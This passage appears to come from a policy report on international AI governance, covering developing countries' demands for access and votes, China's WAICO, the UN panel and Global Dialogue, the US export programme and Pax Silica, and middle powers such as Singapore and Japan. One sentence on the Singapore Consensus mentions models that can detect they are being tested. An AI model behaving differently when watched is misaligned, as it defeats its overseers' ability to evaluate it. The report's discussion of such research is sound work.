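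Under-representation matters partly because safety rules don't affect everyone equally, and even a well-intentioned rule can protect the leaders' position. If a licence to train a large model required a year of outside testing, OpenAI could wait that long, but a new company in Nairobi probably could not. A ban on open-weight models would take away models that a poor country can run on its own computers without a foreign company's continuing permission. Beijing makes the same complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, calling them an attempt to maintain technological hegemony, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

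The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a worrying precedent for countries such as India and Brazil. It allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and required its other members to do without. India has always refused to sign it, arguing that it discriminates. An AI treaty that froze capabilities at their present level would look similarly discriminatory to both countries.

The case for a vote, like the safety argument, rests on the fact that harm from AI can cross borders. If a model trained in California can contribute to an epidemic in Lagos, Nigerians have a reasonable claim to a say in how its developer tests it. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres said in Barbados that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. Political philosophers call this the all-affected principle. It is a good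 argument for giving countries a voice, but a weaker one for giving each state an equal vote, since Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion.

On this view, governments need both access and a vote, because each is little use without the other. A government with a vote but no engineers must rely on someone else's judgement of whether a proposed test is sensible, while access without a vote can be withdrawn without warning, as happened in June 2026 when users everywhere lost two of Anthropic's models because of an American order. The UN panel gives this view some support by tracing the gap between countries to their unequal capacity to influence AI's development, which depends on infrastructure, skills and competent public agencies as well as on access to the technology.

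China fits awkwardly into this argument because, unlike Zambia or Laos, it has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power and many of the best open-weight models. Equal votes would also suit China, which has many friends among developing countries, more than its rival has. Neither point makes the developing countries' complaint less justified.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

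China has built an institution around the equal-voice argument. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, warning of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, with Guterres attending, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African and 12 Asian countries among the members. Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and five others signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, and WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to Cao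 and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation and commits it to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO's practical plans concern access much more than safety. Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News reports in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that WAICO will give priority to building members' capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage open-source development and support the UN's work on AI governance.

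CCTV News also promises that membership will put no unnecessary limits on a country's AI development and will not affect its cooperation with others. Countries would therefore give up little by joining, but WAICO's announced plans also give it no power to inspect a developer or halt a dangerous training run. In November China was still working to get the organisation running, so WAICO has yet to show how it will use even its modest functions.

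The United States, Britain, Japan and every member of the EU were absent from WAICO's original 29 signatories. Vajiram and Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* notes that India was the only one of the five early BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) to stay out. India's absence damages WAICO's claim to speak for the developing world more than America's does. Speakers at a Brookings discussion in July dismissed the organisation as more of an optics exercise than a set of commitments, which is a fair criticism. They were wrong to say that few African countries had joined, since African countries made up more than a third of the signatories.

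China also stands to gain commercially. The Shanghai conference that followed the signing produced a record 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) in intended purchases, a quarter more than the year before, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). If WAICO trains a ministry's staff on Chinese models, the ministry is more likely to buy Chinese cloud services later and to favour technical standards that suit those services. Chinese officials present open source as a way to close the gap between rich and poor countries, as vice-minister Jiang Chenghua did at a G20 meeting in September (Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026)).

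A poor country can still gain from this. China can't take back an open-weight model that has already been downloaded, so the country's access is more secure than with an American subscription. The country can be less sure of getting the next model. Participants in the Brookings discussion observed that Chinese companies, under commercial pressure, were moving towards a mixture of open and staged releases.

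### What the UN panel and Global Dialogue can do

The UN offers a forum that China does not run. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states promised a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly created both by resolution in August 2025. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of that resolution, limits both to non-military AI, so neither can address the military rivalry between Washington and Beijing, which generates much of the distrust. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has separately called for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

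The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. It can assess published research and report on it, but it can't make developers open their laboratories. In their first report, the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This restraint limits the panel's immediate effect but may give it more influence later, since governments in Beijing or Nairobi are more likely to believe an estimate of the danger from a panel drawn from every region than one from an American company.

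The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the stated purpose of discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, and it has no power to adopt binding rules. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it records support for closing the divide between countries, protecting human rights and children, and investing in computing power, data and skills. The summary is not binding and sets no limit on frontier models.

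The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, sent working-level officials to the Dialogue, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the panel will outlast the Dialogue unless states change the arrangement.

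### Limits on frontier AI or access to it

The two arguments for common rules lead to different priorities, as the preparations for Geneva showed. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and measurable progress on capacity. People who chose to write in are not a representative sample, but the pattern fits what each side has to gain. A government with no frontier developer loses definite benefits if it forgoes AI services, in return for protection from a danger it can't measure.

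Much of what developing countries ask for would not make frontier AI more dangerous. Participants at a meeting in Barbados proposed regional pools of chips that would give each country a basic level of computing power. Such a pool could run a health ministry's translation system or test a model in Swahili, but it would be far too small to train a rival to the leading models. Participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, and apparently saw no conflict between the two.

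The conflict is sharpest over the most capable open-weight models. Safety researchers worry that releasing them cannot be reversed, since users can remove the safeguards and share copies. Governments that fear losing access want these models released mainly because the release is irreversible. More training and computing power will not resolve this disagreement. Negotiators would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release openly and offer something in return to the countries that forgo them.

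The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an example of such an exchange. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and rich countries later set up a fund to help them. An AI agreement could combine limits on frontier models with guaranteed access to safer ones. This would be harder to arrange, because manufacturers soon had substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, while a less capable model may be a poor substitute for the best one.

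### Slowness, enforcement and capture

The UN took about 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first meeting of the Dialogue. If AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubled every four to seven months over that period, as the panel estimates for recent systems, it grew roughly eight- to 40-fold. Supporters of common rules can answer that national legislation is slow too. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. A treaty can also set basic duties and let a technical committee update the details, and a few countries can begin without waiting for the rest. These are reasonable replies to the objection that treaties go out of date, but they don't address the delay caused by governments that are reluctant to sign.

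Enforcement is a more serious problem. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, told the New Delhi meeting that standards without an agency to enforce them are strong only on paper. Neither WAICO nor the Dialogue has such an agency. An international agreement could do without one, however, if national regulators enforced it and outside inspectors checked their work. Members could also refuse to trade with states that stayed out, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with the chemicals it controls. Reliable information may be enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties. No UN body can impose those on the United States or China against their will, because both have a veto in the Security Council.

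Some cooperation would be useful even without penalties. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, argued in New Delhi for a common system of reporting AI incidents, which might grow into an international response centre. A government that learns of a near miss abroad can warn its own hospitals or banks, even if no one has punished the developer. Shared reporting would reduce some of the harm from a race, though it would not stop one.

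Powerful states and companies may also capture any body that governments create. China initiated WAICO and will host it. The UN's telecommunication agency has set up an AI for Good Global Commission on which heads of state sit beside executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Supporters of common rules usually reply that the powerful have even more control without such rules, and that a public forum at least obliges them to explain themselves to everyone else. This argument gives small countries a good reason to attend, but it gives the United States and China no reason to obey the rules.

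The two arguments for common rules conflict most over voting. The United States is unlikely to join a body in which other countries could outvote it on rules for its own companies, and without the United States, a limit on frontier AI would leave out most frontier models. The United States and China might join if each had a veto, but that would reproduce the inequality that led developing countries to ask for a vote. As a compromise, the two countries could agree on limits for frontier models between themselves, while a wider body with equal votes handled access, incident reporting and spending from any common fund. Developing countries would have a real say over much that affects them, but not over the models that could do them the most harm.

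## The case for national leadership first

The Trump administration thinks a country gains more say over AI by building and selling the best systems than by negotiating common rules. Its officials also expect a world body to slow the technology down without making it safer. They would leave rules to national governments and try to make American AI the system everyone else builds on.

### The administration's argument

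The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. An ecosystem means the developers, customers and software that depend on a country's chips and models. If a hospital group in Jakarta, for example, trains its staff on American software and connects its records to it, switching becomes expensive, and other suppliers have a reason to make their products compatible. On this view, widespread use creates standards, and diplomats mostly formalize them later.

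Anything that slows adoption therefore means losing influence as well as money. Michael Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science office, called adoption the critical bottleneck in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential he thinks the world left unrealised for decades, and argued that a focus on speculative risks protects incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Vice-President JD Vance (2025) had made a similar argument in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He complained that small firms face endless legal costs under the EU's data protection law, and that some block European users. He added that when a huge company asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company.

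"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi. He argued that governance must be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. An American voter can help remove a Congress that regulates badly but cannot help remove UN officials. Kratsios does want a national framework that protects children and intellectual property, with separate rules for each sector. Vance even called for international regulatory regimes, provided they encouraged AI rather than strangling it. The administration mainly objects to an outside authority over American developers.

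The last part of the argument concerns China. Vance warned that buying subsidised technology from authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The Action Plan's chapter on diplomacy, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), criticises Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In the earlier two-country example, the administration's position amounts to putting the gain from winning, g, very high and the shared harm, H, fairly low, so it would see little reason to accept limits that China might secretly break.

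The administration's policy takes safety more seriously than Vance suggested when he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The Action Plan acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a frontier model gives a particular answer, and that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, to test models in partnership with their developers. It would also require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The plan calls for allies to adopt the same screening, so the administration accepts some shared safety rules when it has written them itself.

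### What buyers of American AI receive

Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The International Trade Administration set out the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A group of companies offers foreign buyers a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. The rules exclude companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, and any open-weight model such a company has developed. Companies submitted 78 applications in the first round, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

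A buyer gets a complete system, and American officials may speed up export licences and help to arrange loans, but the programme guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. In New Delhi Kratsios added a scheme to send technical volunteers to developing countries and a fund at the World Bank. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the programme, warns that the programme has too little money of its own. The Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion left to lend in September 2025, but its chair planned to use this for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. The institute wants the government to reserve about $75 billion for AI exports.

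Buyers give up Chinese components and some of their freedom to promote local firms. Kratsios said that no country would have to choose between completing its AI stack and developing its own AI. Under the rules published two months later, a foreign company can supply its own closed model only in exceptional cases, in its home country, and if the US commerce secretary decides that this serves the US national interest. Mistral could therefore provide a closed model for a package sold in France, but for one sold in Morocco it could provide only an open-weight model that an American company deployed and supported. The America First Policy Institute also lists dissuading "burdensome foreign regulation" as part of the diplomatic help exporters may receive, so a buyer could come under pressure over its safety laws.

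### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Pax Silica began as a response to China's hold over minerals. In September 2025 the United States extended its chip export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. The America First Policy Institute recounts that ten days later China threatened to control any product in the world containing Chinese rare earths, and the United States suspended its rule for a year. The State Department launched Pax Silica that December with seven signatories, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 by August 2026, including 24 countries and the EU.

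In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. In return they intend to tighten investment security and recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies. The declaration contains no penalties or quotas. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends it as better placed than the alternatives. Thirty-five economies have also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which commits them to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". A signatory could still pass a law on frontier testing, but American negotiators could cite the statement against it.

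The Action Plan's harder demands are that allies copy American export controls and not sell China products that American firms can't sell there. If allies refuse, it recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. This could cost Dutch and Japanese makers of chip equipment a lot of business. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe has a weak bargaining position because it has no coherent semiconductor policy.

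Pax Silica's promise of access has already proved limited for its members. When India joined in February, Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state, said that the signatories were saying no to "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). Yet the June order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models applied to allies too. On 25 June, the day the European Commission signed the declaration for the EU, Helberg explained that Washington was managing the release of its most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners did not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways" (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). That may have been a good reason for the order, but it still left members dependent on a decision in which they had no part.

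### American, French and Indian meanings of sovereign AI

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology available for the benefit of one's people. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, contrasts this with two other meanings. President Macron uses sovereignty to mean independence from concentrated technological power, and sees European language models as a counterweight to foreign firms. Prime Minister Modi uses it to mean building AI at home and keeping control of Indian data.

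These approaches would leave countries with different capabilities if Washington cut off access. A country that had followed Kratsios's advice would keep its data centre and any open-weight models it had downloaded, but it could lose access to closed American models and would get no new chips. France would still have Mistral's models, although Mistral also trains on American chips. India would keep the small, specialised models that Macron praised it for developing. These run on smartphones but can't do everything a frontier model can. Kratsios is right that no country can realistically make the whole stack itself. Governments also mix the approaches, as India did when it launched home-grown models at the summit and joined Pax Silica the same week.

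The choice also affects safety rules. A government that buys American models has to rely on the developer or American regulators to oversee most of what happens before delivery, even if it owns the data center where the models run.

### The Chapel Hill statement and the Carolina Principles

In September 2026 the United States hosted G20 ministers at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Every member, including China and Russia, endorsed two nonbinding documents, a ministerial statement and the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Trump will present the principles to G20 leaders at his Florida golf club in December, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

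Both texts call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions. This is much milder than Kratsios's total rejection of global governance. A government could sign such a text and later join an AI treaty, since joining a treaty is itself a sovereign decision.

The principles favour existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and direct new regulation towards "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They also call for governments to consider what people lose when adoption is delayed. According to prepared remarks in a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, Kratsios had planned to ask countries to "reserve" new regulation for such novel considerations, but the agreed text uses the weaker verb "focus". The Star reports that countries should avoid creating new regulatory bodies,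 but the principles contain no such instruction.

Neither text mentions frontier models, AI-assisted weapons, loss of human control or the reporting of serious incidents, and nor does a companion document on skills, the G20 *AI Prosperity Objectives*. The G20 ministerial statement refers to protecting people from risks in general, and affirms that consumers will decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. Consumers can judge whether a model translates well, but not whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, and they would bear only a small part of the harm if it did.

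The principles nevertheless leave room for a law on frontier AI. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Kratsios himself gave commercial drones as a case for new rules, because existing aviation law was not designed for large-scale deliveries. A minister who wanted compulsory testing could likewise argue that existing product law was not designed for models that can find software flaws by themselves. The countries at Chapel Hill could all agree to the principles because the text obliged them to do so little. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg that governments needed to prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models, but admitted that agreement among so many countries was difficult.

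### Whether market share spreads safety standards

The America First Policy Institute argues that American exports spread American standards. Its examples include CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to other programs. People adopt these technical compatibility standards because others already have. A safeguard against biological misuse spreads less easily, because a bank, for example, gains nothing from having the same one as another bank.

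The institute's historical example is GSM, the European mobile phone standard that beat a technically better American rival and had more than 90 per cent of the market by 2014. The institute attributes its success to persuading more companies to rely on it. But European governments and operators had agreed on GSM in the 1980s, before any of them had a digital network to export, so the example, if anything, supports agreeing on a standard first.

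An American model keeps its developer's safety training when used abroad, just as many Chinese models refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square wherever they run. If American law required a dangerous-capability test before release, foreign customers would benefit too. Washington could also make such a test a condition of joining the exports programme. In the call for proposals, it instead asks companies to describe their privacy and cybersecurity measures, and the list of required contents includes no test for dangerous capabilities. For now, foreign customers get whatever safety work the developers have chosen to do.

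American use of Chinese models is a good test of the whole argument. Some American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Such choices are hard to reconcile with Kratsios's claim that American services are more capable and cost-effective for nearly every application, and suggest that a large lead in investment doesn't guarantee customers even at home. Yet American companies such as Airbnb have not come under Chinese safety law by downloading Chinese models.

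The US government could keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and the Action Plan already calls for leading open models "founded on American values". Supporters can reasonably argue that replacing Chinese models with American ones would at least let American developers choose the original safeguards, even if users could still remove them.

### Incumbents and voters

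Vance's suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation carries some weight against costly licences or rules that apply to every firm, but less against the frontier laws in California and the EU, whose computing thresholds exclude nearly all start-ups. The same suspicion would apply to light regulation, which some incumbents support. The Star reports that Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman all backed the hands-off approach at Chapel Hill. Huang said that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm and leave product safety to companies.

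The appeal to national voters is more persuasive, but the administration applies it unevenly. If governance must be local, French voters may choose strict rules for models sold in France. Yet Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening rules on its technology companies, and Washington has used tariffs to press the EU to loosen its digital laws. At home, the Action Plan would steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, although it promises not to interfere with prudent state laws. American elections also give Nigerians no say over a model that could harm them. Supporters can answer that Nigerians have little control over a UN agency either, and that a national government is easier to sue or vote out when its rules fail.

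### Whether a lead buys time for safety

A large lead could make AI safer if the leader used it to test carefully. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more risks when it can see that a rival is close. The Action Plan gives another reason to value a lead. It says dangers in American models are likely to preview what adversaries will soon have. If an American model finds a flaw in the software that runs power stations, the operators have time to repair it before a Chinese model finds it too. They have this time even if no developer slows down, but they have less of it when rivals are only a few months behind.

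The June order shows that Washington will sometimes delay the use of a model because it is dangerous. But the order restricted who could use two models and left Anthropic free to train the next one. The Action Plan's opening page quotes Trump's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which doesn't specify how large a lead would let developers slow down.

Even a large national lead would not give any one company time to spare. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with China, and a developer that paused for six months could lose customers to an American rival. To use the national lead for safety work, the US government would have to slow all the American developers together, probably with the kind of binding rule the administration has been trying to avoid.

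## The case for middle-sized states as hosts and trusted hubs

Most governments don't have the best AI models to sell. Some hope to gain influence over AI by hosting the talks at which others agree on safety, and to attract companies with clear rules and good testing. When Switzerland offered to hold an AI summit, its government expected to shape the debate on governance while "reinforcing its position as a strong and dynamic research and innovation hub", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025).

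For middle-sized states, safety diplomacy and economic ambition support each other only if hosting gives them some control over the rules and a reputation for trustworthiness brings in business. The evidence that hosts gain influence is stronger than the evidence that trust attracts business.

### How hosting can produce influence

The idea is older than AI. In *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), the political scientists Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal argued that behaviour, rather than size or wealth, makes a state a middle power. Higgott (2026) describes that behaviour as building coalitions around a specific problem and seeking results that benefit everyone. Cooper called it niche diplomacy, in which a country with a modest foreign service concentrates on a few subjects it knows unusually well. His *Niche Diplomacy* (1997) collected studies of how states practised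 it after the Cold War.

*The return of great power relations* (Raby, 2026) credits countries such as Australia and Canada with helping to secure international rules on landmines, small arms and chemical weapons. The landmine treaty shows how a host can change the agenda. Earlier UN talks had produced only restrictions on mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa 14 months later and sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the draft, Norway hosted the final negotiations, and 122 states signed.

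Hosts of AI summits can also choose which question to address. India built the New Delhi summit around "demonstrable impact", with panels on adoption in finance, healthcare and agriculture. Switzerland wants to use its turn as host to press for developing countries' participation and closer links between rule-making and science, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

A host also chooses the guests, and can bring together people whose governments would hesitate to invite one another. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for private channels between governments during an AI-related cyber crisis. In 2017 a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and spread to more than 200,000 systems worldwide.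 Officials need to know whom to call before a crisis like that begins, so a neutral host would have to set up the channel in advance.

Whoever writes the first draft of a treaty decides what the others argue about. Negotiations on chemical weapons had dragged on for years when Australia presented a complete draft treaty in March 1992, and negotiators settled the final text within six months. But by then the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their own stocks. A good draft can't make an unwilling government want an agreement, and it helps most when the main parties already want one and could accept several versions of it, as in the earlier example of two countries choosing between standards.

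After an international meeting, someone has to collect reports, arrange the next session and track which governments have not acted. This work can give a country influence for years, because other governments get used to going through it. A small country can also gain influence by producing technical evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that the safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether AI agents could complete routine tasks without leaking data. Singapore also brought together testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries, who found that applications protected data inconsistently and that their safeguards were inadequate across languages. A developer in California that tests mainly in English could easily miss these problems.

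A limit on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, so a host needs both to take part. AI is a harder subject than landmines in this respect, because the Ottawa treaty led most other countries to give up their mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

Higgott himself now thinks the original account exaggerated how selfless middle powers were and is out of date. He finds Washington largely intolerant of "do-gooders" and expects today's middle powers to hedge, siding with the United States on some issues and China on others. India, for example, works with the American navy while buying Russian oil. Hedging makes them less convincing as champions of common rules, but it suits a business hub that wants customers from both sides.

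### What would make companies come

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents have become a barrier to adoption. According to IAPS, Michael Kratsios, who opposes global rules, likewise named a lack of trust and a lack of regulatory certainty as the two things holding adoption back.

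Trust in AI products enlarges the market everywhere, so it doesn't by itself give any one country an advantage. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, can buy a model tested in Singapore without moving any jobs there. A country gains more than its neighbours only if something ties the business to its territory.

Legal certainty helps tie AI companies to a host state. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so its owner may prefer strict but stable rules to loose ones that the next minister might rewrite. Skilled people are another tie, since safety institutes and universities train testers whom companies want to hire, but this tie is weak if the testers are willing to emigrate.

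Testing and assurance services have the closest connection with diplomacy. A certificate from a Singaporean laboratory is worth little to an exporter unless customers and regulators abroad accept it, and they are more likely to accept it if their governments have agreed on what the test should measure. A country that helps write the common test can sell its experience in applying it. This is the best argument that safety diplomacy can pay for itself, although the market for such services is still much smaller than the market for data centres.

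Finally, a hub may gain by being acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. A multinational could keep its Asian staff there and deal with American and Chinese suppliers under the same courts. But this position is hard to keep when the hub depends on American chips, which need American approval to export. The two governments also disagree on whether to have international rules. In November 2026 Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

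### Singapore

Singapore has done the most to bring American and Chinese experts together. Its government organised conferences in April 2025 and May 2026, each of which led to a "Singapore Consensus" on the most urgent research in AI safety. The 2026 version had a steering committee of 14, with five members from Chinese institutions, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed. Singaporean officials filled four of the seven places on the secretariat. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

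The result is more specific than most summit declarations. It calls for developers to find out what an open-weight model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm, and for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A companion document sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues argue that competitors lose little or nothing by agreeing on research priorities. That is plausible for a method of detecting dangerous behaviour, but less so for research that would also make a company's products more reliable and therefore easier to sell.

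Contributors took part as individuals, so the document does not commit OpenAI or Alibaba to anything. It also changed no laws. Singapore gained a working relationship with researchers on both sides, which other governments would find hard to reproduce quickly.

The commercial benefit is harder to find. Since 2022 Singapore has offered companies AI Verify, a framework and software for testing their own AI systems, and the first *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues in its abstract that a trusted ecosystem gives "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". But Singapore attracted banks and data centres long before it took up AI safety. From 2019 to 2022 it held back new data centres because they use so much electricity and land, and many developers built in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor instead. Companies already wanted to build more than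 Singapore would allow, so a better reputation for safety would not have brought in more data centres. Any benefit from safety work is more likely to appear in testing firms, research jobs and banks' willingness to use AI there.

### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

Japan's strategy shows what patient follow-up can achieve. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process when it chaired the G7 in May 2023, and by December the G7 had adopted guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers. Italy, the next chair, asked for a way to monitor the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire, tested it with companies and opened it in February 2025. Developers answer 39 questions on topics such as how they identify risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the replies without judging them.

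*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. These ran from nine pages to 60. Some described a company's general policies and others discussed particular models, which made them difficult to compare. Many did not distinguish a company's current practices from its plans. The reports described safety evaluations but seldom gave results, such as error rates, that would let an outsider judge whether the safeguards worked. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the scheme took part.

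Companies had reasons to keep the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework loose. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with people from 11 of the companies that reported. Some wrote for business customers, who could use the answers when choosing a supplier, and others for regulators, shareholders or students looking for jobs. Many said that completing the questionnaire had made departments within their company talk to each other. Some participants objected strongly when shown a sample ranking of the reports. A ranking would have helped customers, but it might have discouraged the companies with the most to hide from reporting.

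The process also excludes Chinese companies, and more follow-up won't change that. Only organisations in OECD countries, in members of the related Global Partnership on AI, or in places that have adopted the OECD's AI principles may report. China is in none of these groups, so Alibaba and DeepSeek can't submit a report. Japan started among allies, which won it wide support, including a Friends Group of 57 countries and one region, but left out the second AI power.

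A host's influence shows most clearly in who takes part. Nine of the first 24 reports came from Japan and none from France. In May 2026, during France's turn as G7 chair, the OECD launched a simpler version of the scheme in Paris, and more than 50 organisations promised to use it. The OECD's published list (2026) includes Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also the French companies Mistral AI, Capgemini and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Governments seem to be good at recruiting companies at home. However, Tanner and colleagues point out that when the G7 leaders met in France a month later, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

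Japan has gained a lasting role in the Hiroshima Process, and its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications will hold the Friends Group's third meeting in Tokyo in February 2027. The rules have changed less, and the code of conduct is still voluntary. The OECD lists participants under a Hiroshima brand that it says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, noticed that even within Japan's own scheme, companies stressed EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi (2026), told the Friends Group in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* that AI was a cornerstone of the national growth strategy. But there is no sign yet that the Hiroshima Process has brought Japan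 investment it would otherwise have missed.

### Canada

Canada has strong AI researchers and a prime minister whom people listen to. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, works in Montreal and sat on Singapore's steering committee. The government set up a safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together, warning that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

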